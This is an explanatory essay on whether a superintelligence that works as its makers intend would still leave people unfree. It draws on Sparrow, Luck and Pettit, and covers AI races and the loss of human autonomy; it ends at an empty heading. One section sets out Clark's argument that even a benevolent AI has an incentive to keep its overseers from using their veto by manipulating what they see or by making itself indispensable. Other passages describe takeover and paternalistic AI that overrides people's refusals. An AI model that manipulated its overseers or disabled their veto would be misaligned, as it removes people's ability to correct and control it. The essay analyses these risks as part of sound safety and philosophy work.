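# Arguments against building superintelligence even if it does what we want, and why it may be built anyway

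## Superintelligence and what it would mean for its goals to be met

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field of thought. Most warnings about it concern a machine that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, when it is too late for anyone to stop it. A different argument is that even if the makers succeed and the machine does what they intended, people might still be worse off, for instance because they lose their freedom or any say in who rules them. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "success" means, and writers on the subject mean at least three different things by it.

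### Superintelligence, AGI and the intelligence explosion

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which applies the word to any intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in nearly every field, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, doesn't qualify because it is smart in only one narrow domain. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either, although they manage things that no individual could. They are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would run on, which could be a single computer, a network or even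 cultured brain tissue.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as capable humans. Many people see it as the step before superintelligence, but they disagree about how capable an AI must be to qualify. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, quote two of the best-known definitions. Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, while OpenAI's charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do most economically valuable work better than humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a stricter standard, the level of the most competent humans. The size of the gap between AGI and superintelligence therefore depends on which definition of AGI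 is used.

The argument that the distance might shrink very fast comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in a 1965 paper that Gizmodo quotes. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that proviso. Good did not argue for restraint. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, a sentence that appears as the first entry in organism.earth's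 *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

Good's argument implies that machines would keep getting more intelligent, but it doesn't establish how quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could be very slow. Bostrom thought the rise from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a rapid rise seriously, but they count the philosopher David Thorstad's work among the strongest cases against it. They also report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

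### How far AI had come by late 2026

By then, AI had helped to do things in some fields that no human had managed alone. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question, in September.

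For more ordinary work, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models. But those tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier work, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

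Because of that unevenness, these systems don't meet Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in practically every field. Some researchers think AGI has already arrived, while others doubt that superintelligence is near. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Since then, estimates of when AGI will arrive have become earlier.

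### Three ways for its goals to be met

Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what people want it to pursue. Jha and colleagues observe that the word leaves open what is being aligned, and with what. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does its task, others if its use does society no harm, and others if it is not steering towards outcomes such as a takeover. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, is aligned in the first sense but not in the second if it leaves its users addicted or polarised.

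The second blank has more proposed answers than the first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives six: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices suggest they want), informed preferences, interests and values. For judging the best case, a coarser division based on who makes the final decision is enough.

**Obedience.** The system does what the person in charge tells it to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes doing what a person instructs from doing what they intend, and reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that AI should not follow instructions with extreme literalness. The usual aim is therefore intent alignment, where an AI tries to do what its users or makers intend. Gabriel adds that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. Bostrom saw nothing implausible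 in a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to serve humanity "or some particular human" and that has no wish to revolt.

Under **guardianship**, the system secures what it judges to be people's welfare, whether or not they agree. This is one form of what writers call friendly AI. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) distinguishes friendly AI from aligned AI. An aligned system has only goals that fit with ours, while a friendly one is well disposed to us but may have some goals that do not fit. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Luck quotes, calls it paternalism when someone interferes in your choices based on their own judgment of your interests. This is still paternalism when their judgment is better than yours.

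**Reflective wishes.** The system does what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. When the idea is applied to everyone, as Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* summarises it, the system would act on what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

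Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person's present self. The distance is short in the case of Fred and the box, where Fred would agree in a second. At long distance, the person would find the supposed wish incomprehensible and could hardly tell a system acting on it from a guardian. Yudkowsky saw this danger, and wrote that between humans, a friend's considered "I still disagree" should settle the matter. He did not extend the rule to a superintelligence, because a genie that explains why a wish is deadly and then grants it on Fred's insistence seemed to him little better than a murderer. He did want the extrapolated wishes to carry more weight as vetoes than as positive commands.

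Suppose a health ministry tells a superintelligence to end a deadly infectious disease. The surest method is a vaccine that spreads from person to person and immunises everyone within a year, including people who refuse vaccination. A campaign that vaccinated only volunteers would take much longer, and many people would die before it finished.

The obedient system releases the vaccine if the minister wants speed. If he is worried about the next election, it treats only volunteers, and the deaths follow. The guardian goes ahead if it judges that the lives saved outweigh the affront of treating people without asking, and it takes the ministry's objection into account as one more fact. It might also decide that the ministry had picked the wrong target, and act to reduce people's drinking. A system that follows reflective wishes has to work out what people would say once they fully understood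 the vaccine. Perhaps those who refuse it would change their minds, as Fred would. Or perhaps nearly everyone, including those willing to take it, would rather accept the deaths than live under something that treats them without asking, so the system waits.

In each version the machine works as its makers intended and someone still has reason to object, but the objections differ. Fear of the minister's power is an argument against an obedient machine but not against a guardian. Someone who resents the guardian may still accept a machine that takes orders.

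### Why the best case matters

The bleakest well-known picture of a good outcome is 56 years old. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quoted the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky on what would happen once computers got control. People might never win it back, he thought, and would live only as long as the machines allowed: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In the article, the remark follows a scenario in which a computer running the economy or the nuclear defences rates its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky was describing good luck after a failure. Later writers, Luck among them, take the pets as a picture of the best that even friendly AI might bring. Some people like the picture. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who said in 2015 that "we want to be the family pet". The philosopher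 Robert Sparrow does not, and argues that a benevolent master is still a master. (Minsky also told Darrach that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, which says something about forecasts in this field, though the remark about pets does not depend on the date.)

Luck uses the example of boarding a plane to explain why this disagreement matters. Normally the best case is a safe arrival and the worst is a crash that kills everyone. People know this, have some idea of the odds, and board. But if the worst case is still a crash and the best case is a hijacking in which the passengers get off safely after a traumatic few days, nobody needs to know the odds to see that boarding is a bad idea.

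Let *s* be the value of a future without superintelligence. Building it leads to one of several outcomes with values *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. The expected value of building is the average *p*₁*v*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ, which can't exceed the largest of the *v*'s. If even the largest is below *s*, building is worse than not building whatever the probabilities are, although much of the argument about AI risk concerns those probabilities.

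But the argument works only if even the best outcome is no better than *s*. If a single outcome is better, however improbable, the odds matter again. Luck himself doubts that the best case is bad. He argues that domination by the right kind of agent might be acceptable, though he admits he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be that kind of agent.

He adds in a footnote that the comparison assumes the other options are not worse. Someone whose city is on fire might reasonably board the hijacked plane. Bostrom lists the elimination of ageing and disease among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, so for a person who is dying, not building one could mean losing the chance of a cure. It is also unclear what declining to build superintelligence would achieve when other people are building it.

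### Whether it is desirable and whether anyone will build it

Whether superintelligence is desirable is a question about everybody's future, but a small number of companies and governments will decide whether to build it, each weighing its own options against what it expects the others to do. A government could believe that a world without superintelligence is best and still prefer building it to letting a rival build it first. Rendall and colleagues describe this possibility for the United States and China. The mere belief that the first to build it could dominate the world risks setting off a race, even though at most one side can win and both could lose control of the result. Superintelligence may therefore be built even if it is undesirable, but a race is not certain. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United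 States not to provoke it.

The prediction also affects the judgement, because of the point in Luck's footnote. The plane argument applies as it stands if everyone refrains, since the alternative to superintelligence is then a world without it. But if one country refrains and another goes ahead, the alternative is the other country's superintelligence, which may be worse. A person can consistently think that nobody should build superintelligence and that, if somebody is going to, it should be us. Much of the confusion in public argument comes from mistaking the second claim for a denial of the first.

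### The main camps

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps by what each assumes about the pace of progress and human control.

| Camp | Pace | Can people control it? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence soon, by some forecasts between 2026 and 2029 | Yes, its operators can | The first to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals |
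| Extinction | Much the same | No, not with the methods now in prospect | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, by sudden takeover or by handing over control step by step |
| Replacement | Slower | Less pressing, since AI does not overturn the existing order | AI takes over some or most human work; wealth and power may concentrate, but an economy with people in it continues |

As Amadori and colleagues say, the boundaries between the camps aren't sharp, and many experts hedge between them. The map also has no obvious place for someone who objects to superintelligence even if it does what we want. Such a person can accept everything the dominance camp believes about pace and control and still want nobody to build it. Wozniak, by contrast, can accept that people would no longer be in charge and be content with that.

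Some evidence suggests that pessimists and optimists about existential risk from AI differ mainly in their forecasts and their views of what causes what. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a set of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks control is impossible in the long run, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

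Arguments about AI companions went differently. In one pairing, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the reductions in loneliness reported by Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the good that anyone was trying to measure. One podcast is a narrow sample, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Still, the dispute over a superintelligence that does what we want looks more like this kind, because two people could agree on every forecast, including which diseases it would cure, and still disagree about whether to want it.

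## Whether people could be free under a benevolent superintelligence

A friendly AI would wish people well and might treat them better than any government has. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that they would be its slaves all the same. It could interfere in anything they did, and he thinks this power alone would make them unfree, even if the AI never used it. Luck, who rejects the conclusion, sets the argument out in steps:

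1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow supports step 3 by arguing that a friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices, and that having this ability means dominating them. He admits that he struggles to form an opinion on whether anyone will build such a machine. He concludes that people who think AI research might produce one have a strong reason to want the research halted, and that their worry about how to make the machine friendly is a distraction.

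Step 2 is true by definition if being free means living without domination. But that is only one view of freedom, and most of the argument depends on it.

### What domination is

Domination is subjection to a power that could interfere in your choices without your control, even if it never does. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Rome, where the model of an unfree person was the slave, who depended on a master's will however much latitude the master allowed. Philosophers call the modern version republican, after the Roman republic. In the 1997 formulation that Sparrow uses, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

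- It has the capacity to interfere.
- It can do so arbitrarily.
- The interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Interference includes more than force. Pettit counts removing an option, replacing it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Deception and manipulation therefore count as interference, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at both.

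Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean something close to "unchecked", meaning that the holder of the power can interfere or not, more or less at will. The word can mislead because it also suggests caprice or unfairness, which a friendly AI wouldn't show. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but who lets her say anything at election time. She speaks as she likes, but only with permission that the employer could have refused. The employer's kindness affects how he uses his power, but he still has it.

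Pettit makes the same point with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife. Even if he were entirely well disposed to her and regretted having that power, Nora would still depend on his will, and it would take a change in the law to free her.

Under the third condition, not every small dependence is objectionable. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it extends to what he calls the basic liberties, such as managing your own affairs, choosing your associates, moving house and making contracts. A superintelligence that could interfere with any of these liberties would make you unfree, but an AI that could interfere only in trivial matters would not.

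### Contesting power, and looking it in the eye

Governments interfere with people all the time, through taxes and police, so the theory needs some way to distinguish a free citizen from a slave. Pettit argues that power is compatible with freedom if it is contestable, that is, if the people under it can effectively challenge decisions that don't reflect their interests or ideas. In Sparrow's phrase, power must be "hostage to reason", which means a government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept. If it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it.

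A citizen can lose an argument and still be free. Pettit imagines people who learn that the state will build a prison in their backyard. If they share equally in an adequate system for controlling the state, they have good reason to regard the decision as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will. Under a friendly superintelligence, they might also have reason to think that nobody wished them ill, but their reason would be the machine's character, and they would have no share in controlling the machine.

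In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in intellect. For example, people can contest an interference only if they can tell that it is arbitrary. Rost requires that people be able to override an artificial governor without needing abilities they don't have. He thinks better institutions could fix some of the problems with giving authority to a superintelligence, such as the growth of its remit, but he doesn't include domination among them. Where the gap in capability is permanent, he thinks the problem of domination calls for new political theory.

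Pettit's other test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, whatever their differences in wealth. Sparrow notes that an AI is unlikely to have eyes, and that looking into its security cameras won't reassure anyone. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to their owners, and to struggle to make plans while wondering how it will react.

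That prediction might be wrong, since people who grow up with a friendly superintelligence might feel entirely at ease. Sparrow uses the test partly as a guide to whether people feel dominated, on the assumption that they usually judge their relationships accurately. Pettit applies it more strictly, by whether people have good reason for fear or deference because of the other's power, regardless of how they feel. How much fear a slave or a citizen feels also depends on how brave they are. So Wozniak's cheerful wish to be the family pet doesn't show that the pet is free.

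### Good intentions, consultation and hard-wiring

One could object that an AI that interfered only in people's interests wouldn't be interfering arbitrarily. Pettit's 1997 wording partly supports this, because it ties arbitrariness to a failure to track the interests of those affected. But he meant that power is non-arbitrary only if something *forces* it to track those interests, as the people themselves judge them. The guardian in the vaccine example may be right about what is good for the people who refused, but nothing forces it to go by their judgement. Sparrow compares it to a benevolent dictator and holds that power used for our good is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

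The AI could consult people first, acting as an executive and leaving the legislating to them, an idea Sparrow takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Sparrow grants that the idea has some merit, since people can plainly use AI as a tool for their own ends. But to be "hostage to reason" in his sense, the AI must not only listen to people but also be something they can force to comply, and consultation doesn't give them that power. If the public votes to vaccinate only volunteers and the AI goes along, people get their way because the AI lets them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which is why they worry about making it friendly.

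An obedient machine would therefore still dominate people unless someone could enforce its obedience. If someone could, the machine might no longer dominate that person, but the person might use it to dominate everyone else. That danger is part of the question of who commands the machine.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI built so that it can never want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that people would stay free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them, since an AI that merely never will want to could still harm them if it did. He doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence's desires, and he isn't sure that something with hard-wired desires would count as an agent. Hard-wiring its motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests.

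Luck has a good reply to the doubt about agency. Most people are incapable of forming a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them as agents.

Sparrow doesn't resolve a further difficulty. He rejects the weaker guarantee because the AI could harm us if it wanted to, but that is equally true of an AI that *cannot* want to, since its abilities are the same. His reason therefore either rules out both machines or fails. If it fails, a friendly enough AI might leave people free, and Sparrow would be left with the practical objection that nobody knows how to build one.

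Pettit distinguishes an agent that can interfere with you now from the possibility that some agent will be able to later. You are dominated only in the first case, and you then have a grievance however unlikely the agent is to interfere. A power that nobody holds yet should worry you only in proportion to the chance that someone will gain it. By this standard, no superintelligence dominates anyone today, and one that had no means of acting on the world would be only a possible master. Once it had the means, it would dominate people even if it were very unlikely to interfere. But Pettit is thinking of agents whose will might change, and the distinction doesn't settle whether an agent whose will cannot change would dominate anyone.

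Other republicans give more weight to how likely interference is. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, treats people as unfree when they face a *risk* of arbitrary interference. If this is right, making an AI reliably friendly would make people somewhat freer, and it would be odd to call that work a distraction.

Another argument is that a machine can't dominate anyone because it has no will. According to Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), Sparks and Jayaram argue on this ground that government by algorithm could reduce domination by removing the discretion of moody or biased officials. They add that citizens need equal influence over the algorithm, or it may just transmit the will of its makers. The argument has some force for a program that scores loan applications, but much less for a superintelligence. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal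 as circumstances change, guided by its representations of those circumstances, and a superintelligence that ran a country would do that better than any official.

### If freedom is something else

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as being able to act without obstruction by others. On this view, as Hamilton explains, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is free, at least while the master remains kind. If so, step 3 of Sparrow's argument fails, because a superintelligence would reduce people's freedom only to the extent that it interfered with them. The vaccine guardian would wrong only the people who refused. For a republican, however, everyone under the guardian is unfree, including the volunteers, and would be unfree even if it had decided to wait.

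Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook domination because negative liberty is so influential in the culture, and because some of their funding comes from people and companies that already have great power over others. That might explain why they hold their view, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong. Hamilton makes the better argument that a slave who expects his master to intervene will adjust his behavior to suit the master, who thus controls him without acting. But this argument applies only where the weaker party expects a reaction. People who were correctly certain that the AI would never punish or obstruct them would have nothing to adjust to. The two sides would then disagree about whether a power that nobody will ever use is bad in itself, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

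Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, explains the wrong of slavery differently. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks people chiefly have reason to resent *inferiority* to another person, and that only natural persons can stand in that relation. Kolodny meant to exclude states and other collective bodies, but a machine isn't a natural person either. The word "pet" stings largely because it implies low rank, but on Kolodny's view a superintelligence might not outrank us in the sense that matters, any more than a state does. Pettit replies that people under a master complain first of being vulnerable to his power, and that a collective body can have such power too. Sparrow's argument depends only on this complaint about vulnerability, but without the insult of low rank, fewer people may see life under a superintelligence as slavery.

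### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies to Sparrow by applying the same argument to God instead of the AI. Philosophers of religion have thought about agents far more powerful than people for well over a millennium, and Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God: an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such an agent knows which actions are best, and no irrational influence keeps it from doing them, so it is also perfectly good. It must be able to intervene in the world, but it need never do so.

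Sparrow's objections to the AI all seem to apply to this God. God's goodness gives people no control over what God does. God might consult them before sending a flood, but they couldn't remove God from power if they disliked the decision. God cannot form an immoral desire, yet believers don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. And nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should want God not to exist. Luck argues that anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not one exists, has to give up one of Sparrow's premises.

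He gives up the first, and uses two imagined futures to explain why. In one, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against human interests. People use it to develop technologies that transform them and, despite the AI's efforts, make them decadent. Afraid of losing their luxuries, they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one, and eventually destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other future, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate. Events are the same up to the attack, which the AI stops.

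Luck thinks the future in which the AI intervenes is better all things considered, although people in it are dominated and don't get what they want. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He calls this being "optimally free", which means being as free as we can be, given a dominator that would interfere only if it was right to do so. Such a dominator would not prevent every wrong. Luck thinks it should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but not from scolding the child a little too harshly, because the interference has a downside of its own.

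Sparrow could respond by accepting the conclusion about God, which is surprising but not contradictory. He could also point out that nobody has to decide whether to create God, and that Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and might fail.

The two futures face a more serious objection. Both contain a superintelligence, and in both it supplies the technology that corrupts people and presumably lets them attack other civilisations. Luck compares two kinds of AI, but Sparrow asked whether to build any. A future without superintelligence might contain neither the corruption nor the war. Besides, the AI looks good in this comparison because it protects aliens from us. Republicans already accept that a state may stop its citizens from dominating others, under laws the citizens can contest. We would want something to prevent a galactic massacre,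 but that is a poor reason to accept a power that could also rearrange our private lives.

Sparrow and Luck disagree less than they seem to. Sparrow values freedom highly, but he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Luck counts lost freedom as a drawback and writes that a friendly superintelligence "may well be very bad". He argues only that the loss of freedom wouldn't be what made it bad, provided the AI was the right kind of agent, and he isn't sure it would be. Sparrow's practical advice therefore still largely holds, because nobody has shown how to recognise the right kind of agent before it is in charge.

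### Parents and children

Luck also uses the example of parents, who dominate their children, though few people think they should stop. He relies on Gheaus (2020), who argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that removing all domination from child-rearing would harm children. Parents make too many quick decisions to weigh the child's interests in each. Children also need intimacy, which wouldn't survive if someone constantly monitored their parents. So parents must have some power that they could misuse with impunity.

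Gheaus judges whether power over young children is arbitrary by whether it tracks their interests, rather than whether they control it, because they can't exercise that kind of control. Adults can give or withhold consent, so a case for governing children doesn't extend to them without further argument. Luck sees the problem and says he isn't claiming that humanity is too immature to govern itself. He uses the example of children only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

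It does show that, but the rest of Gheaus's paper is less helpful to him. She thinks the domination of children remains regrettable even when other interests outweigh it, and she wants to minimize it. Her main complaint is about parents' monopoly, their current right to shut other adults out of a child's life. She would remove that right except where the child's good requires it. Every child would have lasting relationships with several caring adults, perhaps through universal day care and a secular form of godparenting, and could turn to one when another failed. Children would make more of their own choices as they matured. She also rejects relying on parents' virtue alone, because republicans have never trusted rulers' good character to restrain them.

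A single friendly superintelligence would be a monopoly restrained only by its own good character, and the people under it would have nobody else to turn to. The comparison with parenthood, if it holds, favours several independent systems, none able to shut out the others, and a plan for people to outgrow them. It remains an open question whether several superintelligences would check one another or combine.

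The analogy is also limited because humanity doesn't yet depend on a superintelligence as a child depends on a parent. In the short post *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus observes that a benevolent slave-owner who reads Pettit can free his slaves, while a parent who gave up custody to the state would hardly be helping the child. She adds that people can't all solve the problem by not having children. Humanity can still consider whether to build a superintelligence, though it's uncertain whether everyone would refrain.

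### Whether a better moral judge would police us

Luck's AI steps in to prevent an atrocity, but it is much less clear where an AI with better morals than ours would stop. Price and Vold (2018), in *Living with artificial intelligence*, argue that safety requires machines that are ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, because humans are "far from reliably human-friendly". For example, we ignore the suffering of strangers, and an AI that learned from us that some suffering doesn't matter might be dangerous even to the people who taught it.

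Price and Vold see two problems with aiming higher. The first is how to tell machines what to look for when people are confused about their own ideals. The second, which they call the "destination" problem, is what happens if the machines find it. An AI that kept to the moral high ground might discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. It might do this so well that nobody noticed the constraints. Price and Vold ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

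Price and Vold accept that people are better off without some freedoms, such as the freedom to keep slaves, put children to work in factories or smoke in restaurants. But in these cases, they write, we were "denying ourselves" the freedom. A republican would stress that wording, because people argued about the rules, passed laws and could have repealed them. An AI that stopped people from favouring their relatives might be enforcing an equally good rule, but one that they hadn't made and couldn't undo.

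Price and Vold suggest that an AI might allocate a health service's resources more fairly and efficiently than people do, which would benefit patients and taxpayers but deprive senior doctors of some of their discretion. Few patients would object, but the doctors would be losing power over other people, and the health service could stop using the AI. Losing discretion is much more objectionable when people lose it over their own lives and nobody can switch the AI off.

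### A veto that nobody uses

One compromise is to let the superintelligence run things and keep a human veto for emergencies. If the AI is as good as its makers hope, people might not use the veto for years. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even an AI whose goal really is human welfare might have reason to make sure nobody uses it.

Let *X* be how fully the AI can expect to achieve its goal if nobody intervenes, *v* the probability that its overseers use their veto, and *L* the expected loss to the goal if they do. The AI can then expect *X* − *vL*. Lowering *v* without otherwise setting back the goal raises this amount, whatever the goal is, provided the AI treats a veto as a loss and never as a useful correction. An AI devoted to human welfare can't gain by killing everyone, because that would destroy what it values. But it can lower *v* without hurting anybody, for example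 by making itself indispensable or influencing what the overseers see and believe.

Manipulating the overseers does harm them, if their autonomy is part of their welfare. But there are so few overseers that when an AI adds up the welfare of a whole population, the harm to them barely changes the total. Clark makes simplifying assumptions, most of them chosen to make manipulation look less attractive to the AI, and shows that under them the harm deters the AI only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would gain by manipulating them. If it stood to gain one per cent, at least one person in every hundred would have to be an overseer.

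The result describes an incentive and doesn't predict behaviour. If a veto was already very unlikely, the AI would gain too little from manipulation to make it worthwhile. An AI that was unsure of its goal, or that expected overseers to catch its mistakes, might prefer to keep the veto working, and Clark acknowledges that people dispute how common AIs with neither trait will be. He also finds that the gap closes if being ruled without accountability counts as a harm to everyone who is ruled, as it does on Pettit's theory, because capturing a few officials would then harm the whole population. The dispute about the meaning of freedom therefore affects what goal a designer should specify, since a goal of only health and happiness would leave out the part that protects the veto.

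Clark argues that even if nobody has needed the veto, people may have lost it, depending on who is responsible for its going unused. Clark considers a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone stands ready to make a person act in a certain way but never has to, because the person does it anyway. Frankfurt concluded that the person is fully responsible and that the idle intervener makes no difference. This might suggest that a veto is just as good if it is never used. Clark thinks the veto is still effective if the overseers hold back for their own reasons, having seen accurately what the AI does, but not if they hold back because the AI has arranged what they know or what they can do.

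Sparrow could accept all this and still object. Suppose the AI values human control and leaves the veto alone. If it could disable the veto whenever it liked, people would have their veto only by its permission, as Pettit's worker has her free speech. Only a veto that the AI could not disable would answer his objection. Clark notes, but sets aside, the problem that a power to stop the AI at any time and for any reason is arbitrary power over the AI. If the AI were the kind of being whose freedom matters, Pettit's theory would condemn its makers too.

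An overseer may be unable to tell whether an AI has earned people's trust or engineered it, because in both cases nobody uses the veto. Telling the difference requires someone who can judge what the AI is doing, and people who have long relied on it may have lost that skill. If they have, then by Clark's test any further decline in their willingness to intervene counts as capture, even if the AI has deceived no one, because they can no longer make an informed decision to leave it alone.

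## How people could lose the ability to decide for themselves

People could stop running their own lives even if nobody forces them to. They might hand over one decision at a time to an AI that decides better than they do, each time for a good reason, and discover years later that they can't go back to deciding for themselves. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that this could happen even if the AI always acts in humanity's best interests. He defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of your own life from your own motives, without external control. He worries that people would stop making their own decisions, which is different from being under a master's power, because someone in that position may still make all her own decisions with the master's permission.

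### Deferring one decision at a time

Krook's argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and no reward can adequately compensate for losing their autonomy.
2. AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions as it improves, until deciding for themselves becomes illogical because it only makes things worse.
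4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will prefer them, and society will resist human decision-making.

Suppose a farmer picks the right week to sow in seven years out of ten, and an AI gets it right in eight. It makes sense for her to follow the AI every spring. But after fifteen years without practice, she would get it right in only five years out of ten. The AI's lead has tripled even though the AI is no better than before, and she is also worse at noticing when its advice is bad. By then her bank may refuse to lend to anyone who doesn't follow the AI's advice.

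None of her yearly choices was foolish. But if she had foreseen that she would lose the ability to decide for herself, she could have done so every few springs to stay in practice, with a slightly higher risk of a bad harvest. Someone who farms only for herself can accept that risk. It is much harder to accept if her neighbours always defer and can undercut her, so whether people can avoid losing this ability depends a good deal on competition.

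Krook supports the third assumption with examples of people who already defer. In one study he cites, 23.1% of students said they had ChatGPT draft their assignments. The head of the dating app Bumble has considered letting users' chatbots date each other to find good matches. These examples show that people are willing to defer, but they could still stop. The fourth assumption, if true, would make the process hard to reverse, and Krook supports it mainly with a comparison.

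### The comparison with conservatorship

In a conservatorship, a judge decides that someone can't protect their own interests and gives a guardian control of their money, property and life choices. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father in charge, even though she kept touring and performing. "I just want my life back," she told the court in 2021. Krook imagines AGI placing the whole human race under a conservatorship for its own good. He thinks this would be justified because people would make worse decisions than the AGI would.

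That last step is not well supported. By Krook's own account, the judge asks whether a person is capable of looking after her interests, not whether someone else would do it better. Most people's savings would grow faster if a good accountant controlled them, but no court treats this as grounds for a conservatorship. The arrival of a superintelligence wouldn't immediately make anyone less capable. The comparison would fit better if people later lost their skills, so its strength depends largely on whether they would.

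Spears also never agreed to the arrangement, whereas the people Krook describes hand over their decisions willingly, at least at first. Her distress is good evidence of how it feels to have a guardian imposed by someone else, but weaker evidence about people who gradually come to have one and are content. She could also appeal to a court, which eventually ended the arrangement, and it isn't clear who could do the same for humanity.

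### Whether anything could compensate for lost autonomy

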